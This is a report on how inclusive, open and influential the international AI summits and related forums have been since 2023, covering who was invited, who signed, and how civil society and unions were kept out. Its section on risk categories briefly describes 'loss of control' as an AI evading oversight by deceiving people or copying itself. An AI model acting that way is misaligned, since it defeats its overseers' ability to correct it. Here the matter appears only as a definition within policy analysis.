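# How inclusive and open government forums on frontier AI risk are in practice

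## The forums, and what inclusion, openness and influence mean

Since 2023 governments have met many times to discuss the dangers of the most capable artificial intelligence systems. These meetings include summits of presidents and prime ministers, United Nations sessions, drafting processes, parliamentary hearings and private talks. This report uses "forum" for any of them that governments convened and that dealt at least partly with AI risk. Critics say that the forums admit too few people, or that they listen to only a few of the many they admit. Defenders answer that small, private meetings get more done.

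### Frontier AI and its risks

The forums deal with frontier AI, a term the British government brought into diplomacy when it hosted the first summit. The UK Government's briefing for that meeting, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the capabilities of today's most advanced models. A general-purpose model can write software, translate a contract and answer questions about chemistry, whereas a narrow system does one job, such as reading X-rays. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) adopted almost the same definition and added narrow systems whose capabilities could cause comparable harm.

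Four AI companies that launched an industry body in July 2023 defined frontier models as those that *exceed* the capabilities of existing ones. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, called this "an undefinable moving-target term" that left existing models outside regulation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*. The British wording, "match or exceed", partly answers his objection because it includes the best current models. But the term still covers different models in 2026 than it did in 2023, and a meeting about frontier AI can overlook the older, simpler systems already used in hiring, housing and the courts.

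A UK Government discussion paper for the first summit grouped the dangers as misuse, loss of control and social harms. Misuse means that a person uses AI to do deliberate damage, for instance with a cyber-attack or a biological weapon. Loss of control means that the system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it. According to the UK Government's press release *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (May 2024), ministers at the second summit, in Seoul, described this more specifically as an AI that evades human oversight by manipulating and deceiving people, or by copying itself and adapting without instruction. Social harms come from wide everyday use of AI, and the usual examples are misinformation, discrimination and the loss of jobs to automation.

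Who ought to attend a forum depends partly on which of these risks it takes up. A session on biological weapons needs weapons specialists and the few companies that build the models, while one on automation concerns trade unions and labour ministries in every country. The British hosts concentrated on misuse and loss of control, and argued that existing international and national processes were better suited to the wider social risks. The summits' declarations have not covered military AI. A note to the 2025 Paris statement, which Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) reproduces, limits the text to civil uses "in line with the approach of previous Summits".

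### The summits, the UN Dialogue and the smaller talks

The AI summit series began at Bletchley Park, an English country house, in November 2023. South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted the next summit in May 2024, with leaders meeting by video and ministers meeting in Seoul. France held the third in Paris in February 2025, with India as co-host, and India held the fourth in New Delhi in February 2026. Switzerland will host the next one in Geneva in 2027. Each summit so far has ended with at least one outcome document, a declaration or statement that governments may sign but that is not legally binding.

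The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a separate process, open to every member state. It comes out of the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital policy that UN members adopted in 2024, and covers AI governance in general. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, an Oxford policy memo, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) argued that the summits could complement the Dialogue because no other forum was devoted specifically to the most capable systems.

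Governments also hold much smaller talks, with company executives or with officials of a rival power. Some take place at the summits. On the second day of the Bletchley summit, a smaller group of leaders, AI developers and civil society representatives agreed on a plan for governments to test new models before release. (Civil society means organisations that are neither government nor business, such as charities, unions and rights groups.) A month before the New Delhi summit, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, wrote that governments and industry had consistently used the summits' second day for closed conversations, with very few civil society figures present. Two rival powers can also meet outside a summit, without issuing a declaration.

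| Summit and date | Host | Stated theme | Published number of participants | Countries endorsing the outcome document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom (Bletchley Park) | Safety of frontier AI | About 100 or about 150 | 28 and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 |
| AI Seoul Summit, 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea and United Kingdom | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Press count of 19 countries represented; no reliable head count | Leaders' declaration: 10 and the EU. Ministers' statement: 27 and the EU |
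| AI Action Summit, 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India (Paris) | Public service AI, future of work, innovation and culture, trust, global governance | Over 1,000, from over 100 countries | About 60; counts differ |
| AI Impact Summit, February 2026 | India (New Delhi) | Impact, with a voice for the Global South and wider access to AI | 600,000 recorded | More than 90 |

The British briefing for Bletchley announced a limit of around 100 participants, and later commentators have repeated that number. The UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), which officials wrote after the event, gives approximately 150 representatives. The smaller number seems to be the planned attendance and the larger one the actual attendance, though neither document explains the difference.

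Some accounts give the Seoul summit 11 endorsements and others 28 because there are two lists of signatories. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists ten countries and the EU for the leaders' text, and 27 countries and the EU for the ministers'. Brazil, China and Ireland were at Bletchley but are not among the signatories of the ministers' statement, whereas Mexico and New Zealand are. The official lists therefore don't support Velasco and colleagues' claim that Seoul brought together the same 28 participants as Bletchley. The lists are also a poor guide to attendance. China sent a delegation to Seoul, although it is not on the ministers' list. Philippine News Agency's *Seoul summit adopts joint ministerial statement on safe, innovative AI* gives the number of countries represented as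 19, fewer than the number that signed. If both figures are right, some governments endorsed a text from a meeting they did not attend.

There are at least four published counts of the Paris statement's signatories. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported 58 countries. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reported 61 countries and regional blocs. Climate Action reported 63 signatories, made up of 61 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, and the trade press reported 64. The counts differ partly because some include regional bodies. Late signatures may also explain some of the difference, as New Zealand's did for Bletchley. The reports agree that the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign.

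New Delhi was the first summit in the series that people could attend without an invitation. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) lists New Delhi's 600,000 recorded participants alongside the 1,000 at Paris and the 100 at Bletchley, but a count of everyone who came to a public event is not comparable to a count of seats at a ministerial meeting. Even for Paris, it is unclear who counts as a participant. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* mentions more than 800 people in preparatory contact groups, some of whom may not have attended the summit itself.

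### Inclusion, openness and influence

Head counts can help measure a forum's inclusion, but not its openness or influence. Inclusion is about which countries, organisations and people take part. Openness is about what people who did not attend can learn about how the organisers chose the guests, what the guests discussed and how decisions were made. Influence is about whether a participant's contribution can change the agenda or the outcome.

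"Participation", the usual word in this debate, does not distinguish inclusion from influence. Velasco and colleagues use it both for being invited and for having the power to shape an agreement, but they also offer a way to separate the two, which they call the level of involvement. At the lowest level, a country attends and observes. At a higher level it contributes to the discussion, and at the highest it negotiates, drafts and endorses the text.

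Companies and charities can be placed on the same scale, but they do not all have a government's power to withhold a signature, which the American and British governments used in Paris. Sixteen AI companies had something similar at Seoul, where they signed their own safety commitments. A trade union or a rights group usually has no signature that the host needs, so its influence has to come from persuasion or from a role in the drafting that the host has agreed to give it.

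Suppose a ministry hosts a forum for 5,000 people from 120 countries, including farmers' unions, disability groups and students, and anyone can watch the panels online. On the last afternoon, the minister reads out a declaration that officials from six countries finished two weeks earlier, so nothing said at the forum could have changed it. The forum is widely inclusive and its panels are open to view, but the drafting is closed and almost nobody has any influence.

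A month later the same ministry holds a private meeting of thirty people and doesn't publish their names. Most are officials and company engineers, but one is a scientist who thinks the companies' safety tests are close to worthless. She says so and persuades the officials, who delete a sentence praising the tests. The meeting is neither inclusive nor open, but a strong critic influences the result.

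The small meeting was not necessarily better. The scientist was there because the ministry picked her, and it need not pick her again. Outsiders cannot find out whether she spoke up, or whether the sentence was removed for another reason. The 5,000 attendees made contacts and heard what governments and companies were planning, which may help them campaign at home.

In *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) report that the New Delhi summit was open to the general public and had civil society sessions in its main programme, but that the organisers kept civil society out on the day the Prime Minister spoke before heads of state and senior executives. They use the term "participation paradox" for the wider pattern, in which civil society gets more invitations to speak but still has hardly any part in setting the agenda or taking decisions.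 They are not neutral, since they helped to run a side event in New Delhi and want a larger role for groups like their own. But Alanoca and Okolo report the same exclusion, citing Alondra Nelson, a former director of the White House science office.

Inclusion and openness are also much easier to measure than influence. Anyone can work out inclusion from a list of participants, if the host publishes one, and can judge openness from which records exist and which ones the host refuses to release. To trace influence, an outsider would need an early draft, some account of who objected to what, and the final text, so a closed forum hides its participants' influence. An unchanged text proves little by itself, because a weak argument can fail even in a fair process.

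### No treaty, no secretariat, no membership

How well a summit does on inclusion, openness and influence depends heavily on its host, because the series has no standing rules. In international politics, the institution usually comes before the meetings. On climate change, governments first agreed on a treaty, the UN Framework Convention, which established a secretariat, a permanent office with its own staff. That office organises the annual climate conferences. According to Velasco and colleagues, the AI summits reversed this order, so any institution would have to grow out of the meetings.

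A forum can have settled arrangements without a treaty. The G7, a club of seven large industrial democracies, has no founding treaty, but its membership and the order of hosts are well known. In the G20, a wider group of major economies, the past, present and next hosts work together to pass on knowledge. The AI summits have had no such arrangements. The host chooses whom to invite and what to discuss. No rule sets how many charities it must admit, whether it must publish a list of participants, or when it must show anyone a draft. A group that the host leaves out can complain in the press, but it has no rule to cite and no one to appeal to.

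The summit series continues through successive promises to meet again. The signatories at Bletchley wrote that they looked forward to meeting again in 2024, and the British chair's summary named South Korea and France as the next hosts. The leaders at Seoul looked forward to a third gathering in France (text available from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024). These promises are not binding. After Paris, some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for the summits to stop so that governments could concentrate on their existing commitments at the UN and elsewhere. India held its summit anyway. Switzerland's turn in 2027 became certain only in New Delhi, and in April 2026 Hickok and colleagues noted that the United Arab Emirates had announced, without any confirmation, that it would co-host in 2027 and host in 2028.

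Velasco and colleagues, who consulted organisers of the earlier summits, thought that informality had made it easier for countries to join, and that a host free to shape its own event would put more prestige and effort into it. Rigid rules might drive governments away. Their evidence was slight, since it came from two summits and the preparations for a third, and they concede in the memo that the determination of particular heads of government could explain the strong engagement just as well. They still recommend more structure, with a small permanent team, published criteria for a core group of countries, and an agenda that three successive hosts would plan together.

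Over a year later, after the Paris and New Delhi summits, Hickok and colleagues still found no governing framework, secretariat or coordinating body. They object that this puts outsiders at a disadvantage. An organisation that doesn't know where the next summit will be, or how its organisers will take submissions, can hardly raise travel money or prepare a position in time, so it reacts late to the host's announcements. Foreign ministries, with permanent staff and embassies, presumably cope better. Hosts are also not bound by their predecessors' admission policies, so the Swiss organisers may keep New Delhi's open admission or return to a guest list of a hundred.

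## How countries are chosen

The British hosts of the Bletchley summit chose among governments twice, first when they sent invitations and again when they divided their guests between the second day's two meetings.

### The second day at Bletchley

In a press release from the first day of the summit, the UK Government (2023) called the attending countries "Leading AI nations" and stressed that they came from across the globe. That label fits the United States and China better than Rwanda, Kenya or the Philippines, which also attended, so the hosts seem to have picked some countries for their AI industries and others for regional spread.

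All the invited governments met on the first day for what the UK Government called a "broad and inclusive" discussion of the risks. The second day was less clear to outsiders. Press reports suggested that China had stayed away or had refused to sign an agreement on testing AI models, but China then announced that its minister had been present.

Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had been the Prime Minister's representative for the summit, told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 8 November 2023 that two meetings had run in parallel (*Oral evidence*, 2023). The Technology Secretary chaired one for ministers from all 28 countries, including China. They agreed to commission a scientific report on frontier AI, for which every government could nominate experts. The Prime Minister chaired the other, which Clifford called "like-mindeds-only". It brought together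 the G7 countries, Australia, Singapore and South Korea with nine companies that build large language models. This second meeting produced the plan to test new models for the most extreme risks before release.

The testing agreement placed greater demands on the companies than anything else at the summit, and only ten of the 28 countries helped to make it. Clifford gave two reasons for leaving China out. He called the main one "jurisdictional" because Chinese AI companies had no customers outside China and Western ones had none inside it, so each side had its own companies to test. He also said that the tests were intrusive and suited countries with shared values and a long record of security cooperation. By his account, the hosts decided early on not to discuss the agreement with China, so China never refused it.

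The jurisdictional reason doesn't explain why the other countries were missing. People in Brazil, India and Kenya could use American chatbots too, so their governments had much the same interest in the tests as Australia's did. The security reason could explain their absence, but it is a reason for choosing allies, and alliances have little to do with where a model is used.

The separation between the two markets has also become a weaker reason for leaving out China. Aaron Bell, one of the MPs, pointed out at the hearing that it might not last. Two years later, the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report by experts mostly from Chinese institutions, cited the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example of how open-source models spread AI capabilities. Anyone can download and run such a model, whether or not its developer has customers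 in their country.

Clifford's account of the planning was not quite consistent. He said the organisers had always intended to hold a session for like-minded countries. He first said they added the ministers' meeting when they realised how much material they had, but a few answers later he described it as part of the original plan. If the meeting was a later addition, the hosts at one stage had in mind a second day that left out most of their guests.

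After the Bletchley summit, the same smaller group of ten countries and the EU made up the leaders' session at Seoul. There they signed the Seoul Declaration and the UK Government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which refers back to the Bletchley session on testing. All ten countries are rich, and none is in Africa or Latin America.

### Who came and who signed

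The records of who attended the Bletchley summit differ on two countries. The UK Government's list of confirmed attendees, published on 31 October 2023, the day before the summit, has 27 governments, or 28 with the host. The Bletchley Declaration also has 28 countries, plus the EU, but it includes Chile, which is not on the attendee list, and omits New Zealand, which is. Chile may have confirmed after the list was published. New Zealand signed the declaration later, and neither the list nor the UK Government's text of the declaration shows whether a New Zealand official was at Bletchley. Velasco and colleagues also count 28 participants, but they include Chile and the EU and leave out the UK.

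The records for Seoul differ much more. The participants list in the UK Government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), which officials updated three weeks after the meeting, has 20 governments. But ministers from 27 countries endorsed the summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), which is presented in its opening words as the result of a discussion at the ministers' session. Eight of the 27 countries are not on the participants list. They may have joined by video or endorsed the text afterwards, or the list may be incomplete. China joined the ministers' discussions, according to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit*, but did not sign the statement.

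Nineteen countries, counting the United Kingdom as host, are in all the Bletchley and Seoul records. Eleven others are in some and missing from the rest:

| Country | Expected at Bletchley | In the Bletchley Declaration | On the Seoul participants list | In the Seoul ministers' statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Chile | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| China | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
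| Indonesia | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ireland | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Israel | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Kenya | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mexico | No | No | No | Yes |
| Netherlands | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| New Zealand | Yes | Joined October 2024 | No | Yes |
| Nigeria | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

If the participants list is complete, Seoul was a narrower meeting than Bletchley. All 20 governments on the list had been at Bletchley. It includes only one of the three African governments that attended Bletchley, Rwanda's, and no Latin American government. The signatures make the meeting look broader, because Chile, Kenya, Mexico and Nigeria endorsed the ministers' statement without being on the list.

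Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, object to inclusion that consists of signing agreements after others have drafted them. ("Global Majority" is their term for roughly the countries that this report calls the Global South.) The lists don't show whether that happened at Seoul, since a government can comment on a draft by email without attending. A country can also help negotiate a text without signing it. Okolo and Raji report that Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay helped negotiate the Council of Europe's AI convention, a binding treaty on AI and human rights, but none had signed it by July 2025.

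### Wider attendance in Paris and New Delhi

France dropped the short guest list for the Paris summit, and Velasco and colleagues expected beforehand that more than 90 countries would attend. The published figure of over 100 is the number of countries participants came from, and some of those countries may have had no official present. The share of the UN's 193 member states that endorsed a summit's text rose from about 15 per cent at Bletchley to nearly half in New Delhi a little over two years later.

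Part of the increase came from the French programme adding culture and the future of work, which concern many governments that have no frontier AI company to supervise. Velasco and colleagues warned that more topics bring in many more technology companies and could draw the summits into older disputes, such as the one over regulating social media. The Paris statement had twice as many signatories as Bletchley's, but the United States, which has the most advanced AI industry, did not sign it.

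The range of host countries widened more slowly than the guest lists. Okolo and Raji found a "glaring absence" of Global Majority leadership in the summits that Britain, South Korea and France led, and called India's turn as host a positive sign. The host decides who comes, so a poorer country gains more from hosting one summit than from attending another country's.

### Four ways to choose, and a proposed core group

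In a memo, Velasco and colleagues describe four ways of selecting countries. The first is host-driven selection, in which the government holding the summit invites whichever countries it likes, as happened at Bletchley. The host can move fast and choose guests who suit the agenda, but attendance may change from one summit to the next, and countries left out may suspect favouritism. To address this, the memo proposes that the previous, current and next hosts draw up the list together, which would also give the next organisers six months to a year to prepare.

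Curated membership would replace the host's discretion with published criteria, such as a country's AI development, its regulation or perhaps its computing power. The members would know one another and could continue discussions from earlier meetings. They might make firmer commitments, and an outsider would know what it had to do to join. But governments would have to agree on the criteria, and a few powerful states could dominate the group.

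A blended model has a permanent core of countries and lets each host invite guests. This keeps some continuity and brings in new countries, but risks friction between permanent members and guests. Universal participation opens the summit to every country, perhaps with a mechanism to balance regional representation. It gives the forum the strongest claim to represent the world, but Velasco and colleagues expect it to make decisions harder to reach, weaken the texts and broaden the agenda.

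None of the four determines how senior a delegation must be. Some countries have sent heads of government to the AI summits and others have sent lower-ranking officials, a difference that Velasco and colleagues think can cause tension. A country whose minister is allowed to attend only the technical session has less chance to influence the result than its place on the list suggests.

Their own proposal combines curated and blended membership in two tracks. Track 1 would deal with the governance of advanced AI, roughly what this report calls frontier AI. Countries would qualify through their AI capabilities, legal authority over leading developers, concentration of experts, or existing or developing regulation. Leading AI companies would join them, as observers if only countries could be members. The host or the Track 1 committee would choose a broader set of countries for Track 2, which would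 cover uses of AI in the public interest and AI's wider effects on society.

The memo suggests 16 members for Track 1: Australia, Canada, China, the European Union, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. This is the Bletchley leaders' group plus China, India, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Arab Emirates. It would leave out 13 of the 28 countries in the Bletchley Declaration, including Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, and would have no African or Latin American members.

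The memo doesn't explain how each of the 16 met the criteria, and Brazil has at least an arguable case for inclusion. Okolo and Raji describe a Brazilian bill that sorts AI systems by risk, requires an assessment before they reach the market and sets penalties. That looks like a developing regulatory framework. The memo says the criteria should be reviewed periodically, so Brazil might get in later, but the existing members would presumably review them.

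Besides taking part in the talks, Track 1 members would set the agenda on advanced AI and choose the summit's hosts, and only they could bid to host. Switzerland is not among the 16 members, so it could not have hosted the 2027 summit under these rules. The memo also recommends rotating the summit between regions, and gives Africa as an example, but Track 1 would have no African member that could bid.

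Google could attend meetings that were closed to Brazil. Two of the memo's 30 authors worked at Google DeepMind, and none of the 30 gave an affiliation in Africa or Latin America. The authors say that not all of them agree with every recommendation.

### A small club or every country

The case for a small club is that a few governments can decide quickly, stay on the subject and put pressure on the companies that build the models. The Bletchley summit is the best evidence for this. The British government decided in the summer of 2023 to hold it and had a testing agreement by November. Clifford thought the timing mattered because he expected companies to spend 10 to 100 times as much on models due in 2024 as on the leading model then available. The full group of 28 also reached an agreement, including a shared definition of frontier AI that had been contentious beforehand, but Clifford acknowledged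 that its declaration had to stay fairly general.

The comparison is imperfect because the ten countries were a small group of allies. Their trust in one another on security may have contributed more to the testing agreement than the group's size did. This matters for the memo's core group, which is also small but includes China. Clifford told MPs that China was unlikely ever to come under the same testing regime, although the two sides' standards might converge. A group that included China could discuss dangers that cross borders, but might have to leave the most intrusive tests to the allies.

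A forum with many members can still focus on a narrow subject, if its members accept one. Velasco and colleagues attribute the success of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, partly to its clearly defined scope.

A stronger argument for including the countries where AI companies are based is that they have the most direct power over those companies, which no agreement among other countries can replace. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, Chesterman (2026) observes that a handful of private companies decide what to build, with what safeguards and when to release it, while states keep considerable power over markets, infrastructure and the companies themselves. But Chesterman also thinks that those who hold power may have little incentive to use it towards a common end. Governments that want their own companies to win could meet often and still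 require very little of them.

Advocates of wide membership point out that a serious failure would harm everyone. The World Internet Conference adds that a regulatory gap in one country could become a risk for all. It calls this the "barrel effect", since a barrel holds water only up to its shortest stave, and proposes a system centred on the UN. China, which was outside the leaders' meeting at Bletchley, has an obvious interest in such a system, but the argument's merits don't depend on who makes it. African researchers had made a more detailed version two years earlier.

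Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, asked how countries of the Global South could affect the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI that escapes human control. They gave four ways:

- A country may have the computers on which someone trains a dangerous model, either in its own supercomputers or in a data centre that sells computing over the internet. India had built 18 supercomputers under a national programme.
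- Its workers may supply the human feedback that developers use in training, in which people judge a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model accordingly.
- Someone there may download an open-source model and train it further.
- Its government may help to write international rules, or obstruct them. The authors point to the influence that such countries had in negotiations on climate change and on drug patents.

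The first two ways support a better-chosen club more than a universal one. They apply to countries with particular facilities or workforces, and two of the authors' main examples, India and Singapore, are already in the memo's core group. Open-source models are a better reason for going wider. Once a model is public, a developer in almost any country with enough computing power can change it, and a rule that only 16 members follow will miss most of those places. (Adan is also an author of the memo, so she evidently saw some merit in both approaches.)

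The fourth way involves resentment. Abungu and colleagues worry that Global South countries might come to see highly capable AI as essential to their development, much as some argued in climate talks that cutting carbon would hold back growth. A government that believed this, and had no part in writing the safety rules, could easily conclude that rich countries wanted to keep the technology for themselves. There is little evidence yet that exclusion from the AI summits has had this effect. Kenya and Nigeria endorsed the Seoul statement even though neither was on the participants list. African governments have also organised among themselves. Okolo and Raji report that a summit in Rwanda in April 2025 drew over 2,000 delegates, and that 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed its declaration on AI development across the continent. This could reflect frustration with forums run by others,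 or simply African governments' own priorities.

Few countries have joined all of the main international agreements on AI. The World Internet Conference cites a 2025 AI safety index that surveyed 40 countries and found that only six had signed all five of the main international declarations and initiatives. It also cites a 2024 UN count of participation in seven prominent AI governance initiatives, which found that seven of the 193 member states had taken part in all of them and 118 in none. Chesterman, who was principal researcher for the UN body that produced the count, identifies the seven states as the members of the G7 and puts the number in none at "fully a hundred", which may be a loose rounding of 118.

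These figures partly reflect which countries were invited. Some of the initiatives came from selective groups that didn't offer their texts to every country. The UN count also predates the Paris and New Delhi summits, so it doesn't reflect the wider participation since then.

Universal bodies also have a weak record. Chesterman recalls that when the UN took up AI governance at its Summit of the Future in 2024, there was no support for ambitious measures and very little money. UNESCO, the UN's educational, scientific and cultural organisation, has 194 member states and adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. That shows that nearly every country can accept a general text on AI, but making a company open its unreleased models to inspection is much harder.

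The right membership depends on the task. Testing unreleased models needs governments that companies and security services will trust, and there may be only ten of those. Rules on open-source models, or a shared account of the dangers, need far more countries. Bletchley was split roughly this way. All 28 governments discussed the risks and could nominate experts for the scientific report, while ten arranged the tests. Velasco and colleagues would instead divide countries mainly by subject. Kenya could join Track 2 to discuss AI in the public interest, but not the Track 1 negotiations on the most dangerous systems. Letting an outer circle of countries comment on Track 1 drafts and send experts to its technical meetings would take up some of the core group's time, but the security tests would stay as private as before.

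## How companies, researchers and civil society get in

Governments were a minority of the organisations at the Bletchley summit. The UK Government's list of confirmed attendees has 27 governments besides the host, 7 multilateral bodies such as UNESCO, 40 companies and related bodies, and 46 organisations under the heading "academia and civil society". A government that misses one summit can lobby the next host through its embassy, but a charity or trade union usually has no such channel and depends on the host wanting an organisation of its kind.

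### The 46 at Bletchley

"Academia and civil society" covered almost everyone who came from neither a government nor a company. The table sorts the 46 by their main activity, though a few could go in a different row. For example, the AI Now Institute campaigns as well as doing research, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, works mainly on extreme risks, like the AI safety groups.

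| Kind of body | Number | Organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and academic institutes | 19 | Berkman Center (Harvard), Blavatnik School of Government, Columbia, ETH AI Center, Institute for Advanced Study, Liverpool John Moores, Mila, National University of Cordoba, National University of Singapore, Oxford Internet Institute, Stanford, Stanford Cyber Policy Institute, Université de Montréal, University College Cork, and the universities of Birmingham, California (Berkeley), Oxford, Southern California and Virginia |
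| Think tanks and policy research groups | 7 | Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now Institute, Brookings Institution, Carnegie Endowment, Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Collective Intelligence Project, RAND Corporation |
| State-backed and intergovernmental bodies | 6 | Advanced Research and Invention Agency, African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, Alan Turing Institute, Chinese Academy of Sciences, Responsible AI UK, Technology Innovation Institute |
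| AI safety groups | 5 | Alignment Research Center, Centre for AI Safety, Centre for the Governance of AI, Concordia AI, Future of Life Institute |
| Rights groups | 3 | Algorithmic Justice League, Center for Democracy and Technology, Mozilla Foundation |
| Organisations with members | 3 | British Academy, Partnership on AI, Royal Society |
| Funders | 1 | Open Philanthropy |
| Hard to place | 2 | Cohere for AI, Real ML |

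Universities and academic institutes are by far the largest category, and only three of the 46 are mainly rights groups. Under a looser definition, the Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now and the African Commission would also count, making six.

Some of the 46 are not civil society in any ordinary sense. The African Commission is an organ of the African Union and would fit better with the multilateral bodies. The Technology Innovation Institute belongs to the Abu Dhabi government. Cohere for AI was the research lab of Cohere, a company also on the industry list. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency is a British state research funder, and its chair was Matt Clifford, one of the summit's organisers.

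No trade union is on the list under any heading. The similar totals for academia and civil society (46 organisations) and industry (40) could make this easy to miss. None of the 46 is a membership body for workers, consumers, patients or tenants. Three of them do have members, but the Royal Society and the British Academy elect theirs from among distinguished scholars, and the Partnership on AI draws its members from companies, charities and research institutes. Businesses, however, had two associations of their own at the summit: techUK, the trade body for British technology companies, and the Frontier Model Forum, the frontier developers' industry body.

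The industry list is mixed too. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* counted 34 technology companies among the 40 bodies and found that half of the 40 had their headquarters in the United States. The list also includes Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. Moving these two to the other list would improve the balance slightly, but neither is a union.

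These figures count organisations, and the list doesn't show how many people each one sent. It has 121 bodies, counting the host, so if about 150 representatives attended, as the British chair's summary reported, most bodies must have sent only one person. The American government sent at least two, Vice-President Kamala Harris and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. Some institutions also appear more than once. The University of Oxford has three entries, counting its Internet Institute and the Blavatnik School, and Google has two.

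Guests' views are also hard to infer from the institutions that sent them. A university's only representative might be a computer scientist who wants to build larger models or a lawyer who wants to restrict them. Several of the industry's sharpest critics at Bletchley are listed only under Columbia, Stanford or the Institute for Advanced Study. Guests therefore heard more criticism than the small number of rights groups suggests, although these critics attended as individual experts and did not answer to a membership.

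### Why the hosts wanted about a hundred

Some weeks before the summit, Clifford wrote on X that there would be about 100 attendees, "roughly split" between cabinet ministers, chief executives of frontier AI companies, academics and representatives of international civil society, according to Tech Monitor. An even split would have given academics and civil society half the places between them and companies a quarter. Of the organisations on the published list, 38 per cent were from academia and civil society and a third were from industry. The shares of people attending could have been different.

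UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* reported that the hosts limited attendance because Bletchley Park was a small venue and they wanted a tightly focused meeting. The guest list would be far shorter than that of a UN climate conference, which meant "very tough decisions about invitations". The UK Government's briefing gave only the second reason, that a small and focused discussion was necessary to achieve the summit's objectives.

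Many start-ups and investors asked to come, but Clifford said he thought it appropriate to invite the companies "building the most powerful models" because the summit's subject was frontier risk. Ekaterina Almasque, a partner at the venture capital firm OpenOcean, told Tech Monitor that this would leave decisions without input from start-ups. In response to the worry that the largest companies would use the summit to keep out competitors, Clifford said the aim was the opposite. He said companies with potentially dangerous systems should face more scrutiny, and companies with a narrower focus should be free to innovate.

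This is a reasonable argument for inviting the big developers to be questioned. But the published list shows that the hosts applied the criterion loosely. It includes the German defence start-up Helsing, the cybersecurity company Darktrace, Sony and Salesforce, none of which was known for building the most powerful general-purpose models. UKTN classed 16 of the 34 technology companies as start-ups or slightly older growing firms. Since the hosts made exceptions for companies that weren't developing frontier models, they could also have made one or two for organisations outside the technology industry.

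The criterion fits the second day better. Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that seven of the nine developers at the leaders' meeting had already made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. The hosts added Elon Musk's AI company and the French company Mistral, which they chose partly because it worked on open-source models.

Civil society had far fewer places that day. Amba Kak, the executive director of AI Now, was one of three civil society representatives at the table, according to the AI Now Institute. In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, Kak (2023) warned the leaders and executives that a handful of companies were gaining too much power over the economy, and complained that she was "one of woefully few civil society voices in the room". The Prime Minister had just announced the voluntary agreement on testing models before release. Kak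 welcomed the momentum towards independent testing but called the arrangement fragile. Her seat let her put these objections directly to people with power, but only after the agreement was public.

### Complaints from outside and inside

Two days before the summit opened, more than 100 organisations and individuals sent an open letter to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak. The campaign group Connected by Data, the Trades Union Congress (TUC, the federation of British trade unions) and the Open Rights Group coordinated it. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn) quotes the letter at length. The signatories called the summit a closed-door event and wrote that it had "marginalised" the communities and workers most affected by AI, such as people whom an algorithm had fired or had unfairly profiled when they applied for a loan. They asked for an "equal seat at the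 table" for the communities most exposed to such harms.

The unions that signed included some very large ones. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* lists the International Trade Union Confederation, with 191 million members in 167 countries and territories, and the main American federation, with 12.5 million. Amnesty International, Liberty and Privacy International also signed, and none of them is on the Bletchley list either. A large membership doesn't prove that the members share a view on frontier AI, and probably few have voted on one. But union leaders, unlike the heads of think tanks, have to answer to a membership.

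Stephanie Hare, a technology researcher, had made a similar complaint earlier in *Countdown to the AI Safety Summit*, a collection of short expert comments by Hüsch and colleagues. She wrote that the guest list had no place for unions, civil liberties groups, children's rights organisations or environmental groups, and contrasted it with the first of the US Senate's AI forums, which had included such voices. Her prediction that civil society would be excluded entirely was wrong, because the final list includes some rights groups, but it includes no unions and no children's or environmental organisations.

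Emran Mian, the senior civil servant responsible for digital technology, gave part of the organisers' reply when he appeared beside Clifford before the committee of MPs. When an MP said that some organisations had felt left out, Mian replied that press reports had "massively oversold" a division between civil society groups worried about present harms and technical groups worried about existential ones. He said the government had published its list, and that the organisations on it did not all belong to one camp.

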